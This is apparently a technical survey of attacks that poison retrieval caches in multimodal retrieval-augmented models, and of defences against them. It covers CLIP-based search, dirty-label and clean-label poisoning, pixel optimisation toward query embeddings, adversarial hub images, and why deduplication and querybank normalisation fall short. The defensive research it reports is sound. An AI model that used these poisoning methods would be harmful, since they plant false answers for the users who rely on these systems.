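# Poisoning nearest-neighbour retrieval caches in multimodal models, and defences against it

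## What a retrieval cache is and how someone can tamper with it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches an external store for material relevant to a question, then passes the question and the material to a language model, which writes the answer. An organisation can update the store without retraining the model, and the retrieved material makes the model less likely to invent facts. Multimodal versions store pictures as well as text. If someone asks whether a hummingbird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide, the best evidence may be a photograph, because no article mentions it.

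A retrieval cache is a store of items, each represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. The system searches the store by similarity and uses the nearest entries to produce an answer. Many of these stores draw on sources that outsiders can write to, such as open encyclopedias, discussion sites and product listings. An attacker who gets an item into the store, and gets the search to return it, can change the answer without modifying the model. Researchers call this poisoning, and the inserted item a poisoned item.

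### From a question to its nearest entries

Search by similarity depends on an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the encoder behind many multimodal stores. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and adjusts the networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairings and lower that of the N² − N false ones. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involved more than a billion false pairings. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a rooster and the words "a rooster in a yard" lie close together in the same space.

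The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product alone gives the answer. The retriever, meaning the encoder plus the search step, scores every entry d in the store D against the query q and returns the k best, the top-k:

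R(q, D) = the k entries d in D with the highest sim(E(q), E(d))

Here E is the encoder and sim the similarity measure.

In an example with two-coordinate vectors, a question has the embedding (1, 0) and the store holds two legitimate entries, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). They score 0.8 and 0.6, so with k = 1 the system uses the entry at (0.8, 0.6). If someone adds an entry at (0.96, 0.28), it scores 0.96 and the system uses it instead, although nobody edited or deleted the existing entries. With k = 2, the model would receive both the new entry and the one at (0.8, 0.6), which might contradict each other. For a different question, at (0, 1), the new entry scores only 0.28, below both legitimate entries, so an operator who checked the system with that question would notice no change.

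Retrieval systems differ in which parts of the query and the stored items they compare, and this determines which part of an item an attacker has to tailor to get the item retrieved. *UniIR* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists eight combinations, from a text query that looks for an image to an image-text query that looks for an image-text pair. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system that compares a text question directly with stored images. Its entries are image-text pairs, but only the image counts towards the first ranking. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests that arrangement and also one in which a model writes a caption for every stored image and the retriever compares the question with the captions. In both of its systems the answering model receives the image but never the caption, so the caption can affect which images are retrieved but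 not how the model interprets them.

Where the query and the entry each combine an image and a text, the retriever needs one vector for each side. The common solution with CLIP is to add the image embedding and the text embedding, a method that *Generalized Contrastive Learning for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (2025) describes under the name score fusion. Wei and colleagues give the two parts of the query the weights w₁ and w₂ and the two parts of the entry the weights w₃ and w₄. The score then splits into four similarities:

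score = w₁w₃ (query image · entry image) + w₂w₄ (query text · entry text) + w₁w₄ (query image · entry text) + w₂w₃ (query text · entry image)

Because the terms are added together, a strong match on one can make up for a weak match on another. For example, an entry whose picture closely matches the user's can rank high even if its text is only loosely related.

Retrieval often misses the correct entry even when nobody has tampered with the cache. Wei and colleagues measured recall, the share of queries for which a correct entry appears among the top k results, over a pool of 5.6 million candidates. Their best retriever, a CLIP model with summed embeddings, averaged 48.9%, mostly with k = 5. An attacker's entries in such a store often compete with honest entries that are poor matches.

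Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that examines the first candidates again. *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (2024) uses CLIP and a fast search library to find the most similar images, then a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to reorder them and keep the best few. Ha and colleagues built a similar test system. Their reranker receives the question and an image, in some runs with its caption, and answers whether the image is relevant. The probability of "yes" becomes the image's new score. The reranker keeps only one or two of five candidates, so a poisoned item has to pass both stages.

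The last component is the generator, the vision-language model that writes the answer from the query, the retrieved entries and what it learned in training. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the text-only version of this process into eight steps and places the threat to the store's integrity at the step where the system embeds its documents and stores the vectors. That step normally happens long before the targeted question arrives.

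### Knowledge bases, feature caches and answer caches

The most common retrieval caches are knowledge bases of image-text pairs, and most work on multimodal poisoning concerns them. They can be large, and *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used two collections of Wikipedia material, InfoSeek with 481,782 pairs and OVEN with 335,135.

A feature cache helps a model classify inputs rather than answer questions. *Tip-Adapter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) stores the CLIP embeddings of a few labelled images per class. To classify a new image, it combines the labels of similar stored images, giving closer ones more weight, and adds the result to CLIP's own prediction. A wrong label in the cache therefore feeds directly into the final prediction, with no language model in between that might reject it.

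An answer cache, or semantic cache, reuses past answers so that a model doesn't have to answer the same question twice. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for text. The system stores each answer under the embedding of its question. When the embedding of a new question is close enough to a stored one, the system returns the old answer without running the model, so a false match gives the user the answer to a different question. Providers including AWS and Microsoft have adopted the technique.

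These caches are different from the "KV cache" inside a running language model, which stores the attention layers' intermediate results for words already processed so that the model need not compute them again for every new word. The model does not search the KV cache for similar items. A hybrid, the semantic KV cache, reuses these intermediate results when a new question's embedding falls in the same region as an old one's. In their work on semantic caching, Zhang and colleagues treat this hybrid as open to the same kind of attack as an answer cache.

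### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the usual threat model for retrieval caches, the attacker can add items but cannot read, edit or delete existing ones. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of text systems, calls this insert-only access. The attacker also usually adds few items. Liu and colleagues inserted five pairs for each of 50 targeted questions, 250 in all, or about 0.05% of the InfoSeek store. The danger is greater than that percentage suggests, because a poisoned item competes only with the entries near its question. Their retriever returned three entries, so five well-placed insertions could take all three places.

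*Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) goes beyond insertion by also allowing the attacker to rewrite the captions, tags and descriptions of existing entries while leaving the images unchanged. Strangers can make such edits on an open wiki, but normally not in a shop's product catalogue.

The attacker's goal may be targeted, a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, or untargeted, worse answers across the board. Access to the models varies too. White-box access means that the attacker knows a model's parameters and can use them to optimise an item; black-box access means working without them. Three of the multimodal studies cover much of the range:

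| Study | Goal | Inserted items | Retriever | Reranker and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | targeted | 1 image per question, no text | black-box | black-box |
| Liu and colleagues | targeted | 5 pairs per question | black-box or white-box | black-box (no reranker) |
| Ha and colleagues | targeted | 1 pair per question | black-box or white-box | black-box |
| Ha and colleagues | untargeted | 5 pairs for all questions | white-box | black-box |
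| Ha and colleagues | untargeted | 1 pair for all questions | white-box | white-box |

The term "black-box" is used for attackers with quite different powers. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, a black-box attacker may send queries to the retriever and observe the ranked results, while the weakest attacker in the experiments of Liu and colleagues cannot query any part of the system. Public encoders make the term even less precise, because an attacker can optimise an item on a freely available copy of CLIP and hope that it also works on the victim's retriever.

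What the attacker knows about the future query matters at least as much as what they know about the model. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that most multimodal attacks assume the attacker knows the query in advance, then drops that assumption. It is reasonable for a predictable question about a famous building or a popular product, but much less so for a doctor's query about a particular patient's scan. The attacker may also know the defence and design the poison to pass it, which is called an adaptive attack. Attacks designed without that knowledge are an easy test of a defence.

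How an attacker might insert malicious content depends on the store. If a knowledge base collects public pages, the attacker can edit a wiki or post on a forum. Ha and colleagues describe a malicious seller who uploads a doctored product image or caption to influence a shopping assistant. Moderation can make this harder, and Liu and colleagues note that human reviewers on a site such as Wikipedia may catch a picture that does not fit its description. If many customers share one answer cache, an ordinary request can be enough, because the system stores the resulting answer. Some AI agents also save records of their conversations in a long-term memory, and Tran and colleagues cite an attack that plants false records there through queries alone.

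Incidents outside the laboratory have involved text. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a campaign in which scammers planted false airline phone numbers on compromised government and university websites, so that AI assistants gave them out as official. Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the services affected. Aurascape was publicising its own research, and a web search differs from a private store of embeddings, but in both cases outsiders may be able to add content that a search returns and a model repeats. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026), Microsoft researchers found 50 distinct prompts over 60 days, linked to 31 organisations, that were meant to plant favourable entries about companies in assistants' memories. These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants changed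 their recommendations. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, says that memory poisoning is still mainly something security researchers demonstrate. The evidence for multimodal knowledge bases comes from experiments.

Cache poisoning inserts a harmful item into the cache and leaves the user's question and the model's parameters unchanged. It can affect everyone who later asks a similar question, and deleting the item normally stops it. Two older attacks are easily confused with it. An adversarial perturbation alters the image that a user submits, and affects only that request. Training-data poisoning changes the model's parameters through the examples it learns from, so the remedy may be to train the model again. The methods overlap, since an attacker can apply the pixel-level optimisation used in adversarial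 perturbations to an image before inserting it in the cache. A poisoned item may also carry an instruction to the model instead of false evidence, which is a form of prompt injection, but the retriever still has to return the item first.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Liu and colleagues reduce a successful attack to two conditions, which they take over from earlier work on text. The retrieval condition requires that the poisoned item rank among the top-k for the targeted query. The generation condition requires that the generator give the attacker's answer once it has read the item. In their formal version, for a query q, a poisoned item p and a target answer a:

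sim(E(q), E(p)) > sim(E(q), E(d)) for every honest entry d

G(q, p) = a, where G is the generator

Both conditions are simplifications. When k = 3, an item only has to rank in the top three, so it need not beat every honest entry. And a generator that answers a after reading p alone may answer differently when it also reads honest entries, so an item can meet both conditions and still fail.

Retrieval success is the share of targeted queries for which the retriever returns the poison. The attack success rate is the share that the whole system answers as the attacker wanted. If the retriever returns the poison for 80% of targeted queries and the generator follows it in 70% of those cases, the attack success rate is 56%. The abbreviations vary between papers. Liu and colleagues use "ASR-G" for the success rate of the complete system. Liang and colleagues call that "ASR" and use "ASR-G" for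 tests in which the generator receives the poisoned image directly.

Reported success rates also depend on the choice of questions and the size of the store. Liu and colleagues used 50 questions per dataset, so a single question changes the rate by two percentage points. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that two models had answered wrongly without retrieval, 125 of 229 in one dataset, so the generator had little knowledge of its own to counteract the poison. Liang and colleagues counted only the 4,416 of 6,046 cases in which their software had produced a convincing fake, and they used the same model to approve the fakes and grade the answers. When they increased the store from 1,000 to 30,000 entries, retrieval success for one CLIP retriever fell from 88.65% to 66.75%. A rate from a small test store may therefore overstate the threat to a large one.

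One measure of a defence's side effects is accuracy on clean data, the share of questions that the system answers correctly when the store contains no poison. Before any attack, the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 94% on InfoSeek and 81% on OVEN. A defence that lowers such figures makes the system less accurate for every user in order to protect against a few attackers.

A false positive is a clean item that a defence rejects. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), which covers text answer caches, reports a defence that blocks between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack, at a false-positive rate of 5%. When poisoned items are rare, a filter with that rate can reject far more clean items than poisoned ones. If a filter with the same rates screened the whole InfoSeek store after an attacker inserted 250 poisoned pairs, it would remove at most about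 245 of them, along with some 24,000 clean pairs.

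## Inserting an item aimed at one question

An attacker who wants the system to answer one question wrongly needs a single item that meets both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. An item that only repeats the question will rank high but contain no answer, while a convincing false statement may be too far from the question for the retriever to return it. Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the item into a part that gets it into the top-k and a part that contains the false answer.

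### A part for the retriever and a part for the generator

In their system, the user submits a picture and a question about it. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a golden eagle and asks which bird it shows, and the attacker wants the system to answer "buzzard". The text of the poisoned entry repeats the question, which moves the text's embedding towards that of the query, and includes a short passage that identifies the bird as a buzzard. The entry's picture also helps with retrieval, and the attacker can choose it in two ways.

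In the dirty-label variant, the attacker pairs the user's own picture of a golden eagle with a text about a buzzard. The name comes from research on training-data poisoning, where a "dirty" label visibly doesn't fit its image. In a store of image-text pairs, the text takes the place of the label.

Copying the picture works so well because a perfect image match can make up for a weaker text match. Suppose a retriever uses score fusion with equal weights, so that an entry's score is the sum of its four similarities. If the best legitimate entry has an image similarity of 0.80, a text similarity of 0.60 and two cross-terms of 0.25 each, its score is 1.90. The poisoned entry contains an identical picture, so its image similarity is 1, the maximum. With the same cross-terms, it scores 1.95 and ranks higher even if its text similarity is only 0.45. The attacker can therefore write the false passage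 mainly for its effect on the generator.

This variant requires no access to the retriever, but a moderator who looks at the entry may notice that picture and text disagree. The clean-label variant avoids the mismatch. The attacker starts from a picture that fits the false text, here a photograph of a buzzard, and changes its pixels slightly so that its embedding moves towards that of the user's eagle. If x is the starting picture, x_q the user's picture and δ the change, the attacker looks for

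the δ that maximises sim(E(x + δ), E(x_q)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε limits how much any single pixel value can change, which keeps the picture looking like a buzzard. An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can calculate whether raising or lowering each value would increase the similarity. The usual method takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. Tiny changes are enough because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the optimisation pushes nearly all of them in a useful direction at once.

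In the example above, an unaltered buzzard photograph with an image similarity of 0.70 and a text similarity of 0.60 would score 1.80 and lose to the honest entry at 1.90. Raising the image similarity to 0.85 brings the total to 1.95. The picture only has to outscore the honest entries, so it doesn't need to match the query as well as a copy would.

### Five insertions per question

Liu and colleagues tested both variants on the InfoSeek and OVEN stores, with eight vision-language models as generators. On InfoSeek, the attack success rate averaged 98% for dirty-label poison and 90% for clean-label poison. The models had answered nearly all of these questions correctly before the attack, so the poison mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

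Averaging over eight generators makes these figures less dependent on any one model, but it doesn't increase the number of questions, which is 50 per store. If those questions are a random sample of the ones an attacker might choose, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96% for a rate of 90%, and about 90% to almost 100% for a rate of 98%. The attack clearly works in this setting, but it is less certain how much success an attacker loses by choosing the less conspicuous variant.

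The design also favours the attacker. With n insertions and k places, poisoned entries can make up at most min(n, k)/k of what the generator reads. With five insertions and three places, they can fill every place, leaving no unpoisoned entry to contradict the false answer. The experiment then measures whether a model will repeat a claim that all its evidence supports, and is a poor test of which answer the model gives when the evidence conflicts.

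The same work also tested a filter that removes duplicates as a defence. All five dirty-label entries for a question contain the same picture, so the filter leaves only one of them, and honest entries can take the other two places. With one poisoned entry left, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 54%, which shows that the higher rate depended on inserting several copies.

The dirty-label variant also needs the exact picture that the user will submit. An attacker may have it if people tend to ask about a well-known press photograph or a shop's product image, but not if users take their own photographs. *Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the attacker knows what the picture will show, such as a particular animal or flag. The attacker collects other pictures of the same thing, computes their embeddings and sorts them into clusters. The attacker then uses the cluster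 centres in place of the unknown picture's embedding, optimising each poisoned image towards one of them.

Their system first ranks entries by their pictures alone. A reranker then compares the texts of the leading entries with a combined embedding of the user's picture and question, and passes the best five passages to a generator that reads only text. A poisoned entry therefore needs a picture that ranks highly in the first stage and a text that ranks highly in the second. To write the text, the attacker has a model draft a passage, checks whether the passage leads to the desired answer, and rewrites it if not. Writing a passage took fewer than three model calls on average, and optimising a picture took less than five seconds.

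With five insertions per question, the attack succeeded for 87% of the targeted questions on Encyclopedic VQA, whose store held two million entries, and for 83% on a version of InfoSeek with 100,000 entries. A larger store seems to have offered little protection, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. An optimised image can be closer to the target than legitimate images are, so adding more legitimate entries may not displace it.

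The reranker offered no protection either. The attack succeeded 83% of the time on both datasets without it, no more often than with it. But the attacker in these tests knew the parameters of both the retriever and the reranker and could tailor the poison to each, so a reranker unknown to the attacker might still offer some protection.

Yu and colleagues also varied how many entries the first stage returned:

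| Entries returned by the first stage | Success with OpenAI's CLIP | Success with EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 83% |
| 10 | 85% | 78% |
| 15 | 69% | 65% |
| 20 | 68% | 65% |
| 50 | 65% | 65% |

Retrieving more entries weakens the attack at first, because it brings in honest entries that the attacker cannot push out. Beyond 15 entries, retrieving more makes almost no difference. At 50, honest entries outnumber poisoned ones by at least nine to one, yet the attack still succeeds about two times in three. This is probably because the reranker keeps only five passages, and the attacker has written the poisoned ones to score well with it. The number of items that reach the generator may therefore matter more to an operator than the number the first search returns.

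The paper describes the poisoned pairs as looking normal. The noise is faint, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image if the scale runs from 0 to 1. However, the attacker starts from pictures outside the targeted category, so a text about the target may be paired with a picture of something else. A person who compared the two might notice the mismatch, as with dirty-label poison.

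### A single insertion per question

Ha and colleagues describe what they call a localized attack, in which the attacker can insert only one item per question. Users in their setup ask questions in text alone, so the attacker has no image to copy and must produce one whose embedding is close to the question's.

In the black-box version, the attacker picks a plausible wrong answer, has a language model write a caption that supports it, and has an image generator produce a matching picture. None of these steps uses the victim's retriever. The poisoned picture ranks high only because it shows what the question asks about, which also lets it serve as evidence for the wrong answer. The picture and caption agree, so the pair is clean-label poison in the sense used above.

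In the version with access to the retriever, the attacker starts from the same pair and adjusts the picture. If q is the question, the objective is to find

the δ that maximises cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(q)), with δ again kept within a small bound

Unlike the clean-label objective of Liu and colleagues, which brings one picture closer to another, this objective brings a picture closer to a sentence. Even a photograph that illustrates a question perfectly usually has a cosine similarity to it far below 1, because CLIP is trained only to rank true pairs above false ones. An optimised picture can therefore score higher than any natural photograph of the same subject.

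On MultimodalQA, a set of questions that need several kinds of evidence, the localized attack produced the attacker's answer for up to 71 of 125 questions (about 57%). The generator read only the top-ranked item in this test, so when the poisoned item ranked first, it was the only evidence.

On WebQA, where the generator read two items, the attack success rate was roughly 15% to 23%. With a single insertion, at least one of the two items had to be genuine. This dilution probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets, but their questions also differ. Some WebQA questions require comparing two pictures, and falsifying one may not be enough to produce the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. The attack success rate does not count other wrong answers caused by the poison, although these also harm users.

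*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also steered the answer to a targeted query with a single poisoned sample. The table below compares success rates with the largest share of the generator's evidence that the attacker could control.

| Attack | Insertions per question | Items the generator reads | Largest share of poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, dirty-label, InfoSeek | 5 | 3 | all | 98% |
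| Liu and colleagues, dirty-label after removal of duplicates | 1 | 3 | one third | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues, InfoSeek | 5 | 5 passages | all | 83% |
| Ha and colleagues, MultimodalQA | 1 | 1 | all | up to about 57% |
| Ha and colleagues, WebQA | 1 | 2 | half | about 15–23% |

Within each system that allows a comparison, attacks succeed less often when unpoisoned evidence can reach the generator. Across systems, the share of poisoned evidence predicts success poorly. A single dirty-label entry among three succeeded about as often as an entry in the MultimodalQA test that could be the generator's only evidence. The dirty-label attacker has a copy of the user's picture and so rarely fails at retrieval, while the attacker in the MultimodalQA test needs an artificial picture to outrank real ones that illustrate the same question.

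### Whether the poison works on another retriever

Ha and colleagues also tested their poisoned pictures, without further optimisation, on retrievers other than the one they had made them for. These included OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on public data, and SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google that learns from each image-text pair separately instead of comparing all the pairs in a batch. According to the abstract of the published version, the attack transferred effectively across four retrievers.

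This may be because the pixel changes exploit features that the encoders share, since all of them learned from large collections of captioned web images. Or the pictures could rank high mainly because they show the right subject, which any competent encoder will detect. The black-box version of the attack relies entirely on showing the right subject, and that part of the effect should persist with almost any retriever.

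A private or unusual encoder could give an operator some protection if the inserted picture is retrieved mainly because of its pixel changes. Changing the encoder will help little if the picture is retrieved mainly because of its subject, since a retriever must return relevant pictures to be useful to honest users.

Evidence from a related field suggests that pixel changes alone don't always work against a different model. Liang and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that optimised attacks on systems that retrieve images of document pages lose much of their effect when the attacker cannot use the victim's own model. Their own attack uses no gradients, so it doesn't need the retriever's parameters. It edits a relevant photograph to show a false detail, and with one such picture per question it reached success rates between 40% and 65% on stores of 30,000 entries.

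### Why false text alone failed

The earliest poisoning attacks on retrieval systems inserted only text. Ha and colleagues tested whether false text alone would be enough in their system by attaching a false caption to two kinds of picture.

The retriever never returned the entry when its image was blank, because the caption does not count toward the first score, however well it matches the question.

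When the poisoned entry used the original image, which illustrates the correct answer, the retriever returned that entry for 43% of the questions. This rate could hardly have been much higher, because a copy of a picture has exactly the same similarity to the question as the honest entry it came from, so it can tie with that entry but never beat it. Yet the system gave the attacker's answer for only 6 of 125 questions (4.8%). The picture next to the false caption still supported the correct answer, and even if all six cases came from the 54 questions for which the retriever returned the poison, the generator followed the caption only about one time in nine.

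The false caption failed with the blank image because that image prevented retrieval, and with the original image because the entry was retrieved but its image contradicted the caption. The localized attack avoids both problems by using an image that is relevant to the question and agrees with the false caption.

Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in a system where the user does submit a picture. They adapted PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack on text-only systems, and it succeeded for 2% of the questions on Encyclopedic VQA and 1% on InfoSeek. They call this a "100% failure rate", which is a slight exaggeration. When they inserted the malicious pictures and the malicious texts as separate entries, the success rate was zero. The retriever could return a poisoned picture, but the text that came with it was harmless, and the generator received only text.

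These failures are specific to systems that rank entries by their images. If an entry's text affects its rank, a single adversarial caption per question can succeed. *Hidden in the Metadata* showed this with altered descriptions and unchanged images. Operators should check which part of an entry their retriever compares with the query before relying on reports that text-only poison fails in multimodal systems.

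### How far the success rates carry over

All of these attackers know the question in advance, but some know more about it than others. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has both the wording and the user's picture. In Ha and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs only the wording, and in Yu and colleagues' attack, the wording and the category of the picture. Real users phrase the same question in many ways, and each phrasing has a slightly different embedding, so an item that only just reached the top-k for the original wording may drop out for another. This problem does not arise when users choose from suggested questions.

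The choice of questions also affects the measured success rate. Ha and colleagues left out 104 MultimodalQA questions because models could answer them without retrieval. If the localized attack had failed on all of them, its success rate on the full set would have been 31% instead of 57%. The true figure is probably between the two, and there is some reason to think it is closer to 57%. When Liang and colleagues gave poisoned pictures to models that could answer the question correctly from memory, the models still gave the attacker's answer in more than 60% of cases on average. Knowing the right answer therefore gave the models little protection, at least for the visual details in that test.

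The generators in the three older studies date from 2023 to 2025, and some were small. Yu and colleagues used versions of Mistral and Llama with seven and eight billion parameters. The picture-editing attack reached its 40% to 65% against models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so targeted poisoning still worked on models in use in 2026. Newer and larger models may still handle doubtful evidence better than older ones, but these studies can't establish that because the picture-editing attack differs from the older attacks in almost every other respect.

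Targeting many questions one at a time also takes a lot of work. To change the answers to 1,000 questions at five pairs each, an attacker would have to insert 5,000 pairs, about 1% of the InfoSeek store, and prepare a separate false passage for each question. The global attack of Ha and colleagues reduces this work by using one item that the retriever returns for many unrelated questions.

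## Inserting one item that many questions retrieve

An attacker who wants one item to rank near the top for many unrelated questions can exploit a weakness of similarity search. Even in a store that nobody has tampered with, a few entries, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of far more queries than they are relevant to.

### Why one entry can be close to so many queries

Take an entry with the embedding u and n queries with the embeddings q₁ to qₙ, each of length 1. The entry's average similarity to the queries is

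(1/n) Σ cos(u, qᵢ) = u · c, where c is the mean of the query vectors

An entry that points towards c, the centre of the queries, is therefore closer to them on average than an entry that points elsewhere.

This advantage matters more in higher dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.03 in 1,024. An average advantage of 0.1 would be small compared with the variation between queries in three dimensions, but in 1,024 it is more than three standard deviations, so the entry would outrank most unrelated entries for nearly every query. Real embeddings are not random, and the correct entry usually has a much larger advantage. But when the correct match is weak, an entry near the centre can outrank it.

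Multimodal stores make this easier to exploit because encoders such as CLIP put images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this gap in ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of input, including images, text and audio.

| Items compared | Average cosine similarity |
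|---|---|
| A picture and texts in general | 0.014 |
| A text and other texts | 0.219 |
| A picture and other pictures | 0.292 |
| A picture and its own caption | 0.311 |
| A picture moved towards the centre of the captions, and the individual captions | 0.392 |
| The exact centre of the captions, and the individual captions | 0.454 |

A picture's embedding is hardly closer to that of its own caption than to that of an unrelated picture. Searching pictures with a text still works because the other pictures are even further from the text. An attacker can disrupt the search by changing a picture's pixels until its embedding moves away from the other pictures and towards the centre of the captions. Whatever the altered picture shows, its average similarity to the captions is then 0.392, higher than the 0.311 that a correct picture typically has.

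The altered picture outscores typical correct matches without reaching the centre. Its cosine with the centre is about 0.86 (0.392 / 0.454).

### One picture for 25,000 captions

The same work gave the first clear measurement of how many queries such a picture can be retrieved by. The store held 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection with five human-written captions per photograph, and the 25,000 captions served as queries. To make a hub, the researchers averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then optimised the pixels of a randomly chosen photograph to move its embedding towards that average. They repeated this 100 times.

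With ImageBind, an inserted hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions on average. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102, about 20 times the five it would get if the captions were spread evenly over the 5,000 photographs. With three other encoders, the share of captions for which an inserted hub ranked first ranged from 62% with AudioCLIP, which was poor at finding the right picture even before the attack, to 98% with a version of OpenCLIP.

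A sample of 100 captions is enough because the attacker only has to estimate an average. If the mean of all the caption embeddings has a length of 0.454, as the figures above imply, the mean of 100 random ones should have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with it. The mean of ten would reach only about 0.85. In the experiment, samples larger than 100 brought little improvement.

The average also works much better as a target than any real caption. When the researchers aimed the picture at the most central individual caption, it ranked first for only 12% of queries, compared with 85% for the average. A real caption describes something specific, which moves its embedding away from those of most other captions.

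The standard attack allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 of 255 steps. Halving the limit reduced the share of captions captured to 63%. Raising it to 64 steps, which makes the changes more visible, increased the share only to 92%.

The harm a hub does depends on how many entries the system uses. After the attack, the share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with the correct photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub takes only one place. A generator given a single picture would mostly lose the correct evidence, while one given ten would usually still have it, along with one irrelevant picture.

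These experiments measure only retrieval, with no generator to write an answer. The queries are descriptions of photographs, which are easier to match with pictures than many real questions. The store held only 5,000 pictures, and a hub would probably be less effective in a large one.

### Searching with a picture

A hub is much less effective when the user searches with a picture. The correct entries then lie in the same region as the query, with no gap between them, so they match it much better and are harder for the hub to outrank. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, with one stored picture per species. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it was in the top ten for 87.7%.

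They also attacked an image-search application published by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The application used its own variant of CLIP, but the attackers optimised their pictures on a public one. With the same bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. In a store of about 200 pictures, random ranking would give 0.5% and 2.5%. The correct pictures ranked first for 24.5% of queries, down slightly from 25.4%.

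The Pinecone test shows that the attack can work without access to the exact encoder. It is weaker evidence about commercial databases in general, because the application was a published example with a small store and the attackers' encoder was closely related to the application's. The weakness also comes from the encoder, which a database company doesn't normally choose for its customers.

### Hubs aimed at one subject

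An image retrieved for most queries is easy to notice. An operator who counted how often each entry ranked first would find that natural hubs did so for up to 0.4% of queries, while the attacker's hub ranked first for 85%. An attacker can avoid this by averaging only queries about one subject, so that the hub appears only for questions about it.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues defined subjects in two ways. For word-based hubs, they averaged the embeddings of all captions containing a given word. For cluster-based hubs, they divided the captions into 1,000 clusters with similar embeddings, about 25 captions each, and averaged the embeddings in one cluster. Captions in a cluster can share a theme without sharing words, as "mountain climbing" and "camping" do.

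| Hub | First place, intended captions | First place, all captions |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Word-based | 28.6% | 0.2% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 8.6% |

Word-based hubs do worse because captions that share a word can describe very different scenes. "Car" may appear in a caption about a traffic jam and in one about a dog looking out of a window, so their average is not very close to either.

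The 100% for cluster-based hubs overstates what an attacker could expect, because the researchers tested each hub on the same captions they used to make it. In a fairer test, they made the hubs from captions in other datasets. Cluster-based hubs made from video-clip captions ranked first for 91% of the MS COCO captions in the same cluster, and those made from bird descriptions ranked first for 72%. An attacker with similar queries can therefore make one item that ranks first for most queries on a subject without having seen them.

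The last column of the table also matters for detection. If a cluster-based hub ranks first for 8.6% of all captions, it does so for about 2,150 captions, roughly 20 times as many as the natural hub that ranks first most often. Simply counting first-place rankings would still expose it, but a word-based hub, which ranks first for about 50 captions, would look like an ordinary popular picture.

Zhang and colleagues, not the group that studied hubs, presented the PoisonedEye attack at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. One version targets a single query, and another uses a single poisoned sample to affect a whole class of queries. The second version goes further than the hub experiments because the sample also has to steer a vision-language model's answer. Zhang and colleagues tested PoisonedEye on several query datasets, retrievers and models and call it highly effective.

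### Why corrections for natural hubs miss targeted ones

Natural hubs make search results worse, so researchers already had methods for demoting them. One is querybank normalisation, which keeps a bank of typical queries and compares each entry's similarity to the user's query with its similarity to the queries in the bank:

corrected score = exp(βs) / Σ exp(βs_b)

Here s is the entry's similarity to the user's query, s_b is its similarity to query b in the bank, and the constant β sets the strength of the correction. The system applies the correction when queries in the bank also retrieve the top-ranked entry.

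Suppose a universal hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to every query in the bank. Its corrected score is low because it matches the user's query no better than the others. A genuine image with a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and 0.01 to the bank queries has an advantage of 0.30, so it ranks above the hub. A hub aimed at one subject might have a similarity of 0.50 to the user's query and 0.10 to the bank queries. Its advantage is 0.40, so it still ranks above the genuine image after the correction.

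With normalisation, the share of captions for which a universal hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to 0%. On their intended captions, the share fell only from 100% to 95.3% for cluster-based hubs and from 28.6% to 22.9% for word-based hubs. Across all captions, the share for cluster-based hubs fell from 8.6% to 0.1%. Normalisation therefore removed the unintended results that might have exposed the cluster-based hubs and left nearly all of the intended ones. An operator who counts results to detect hubs should do so before applying normalisation.

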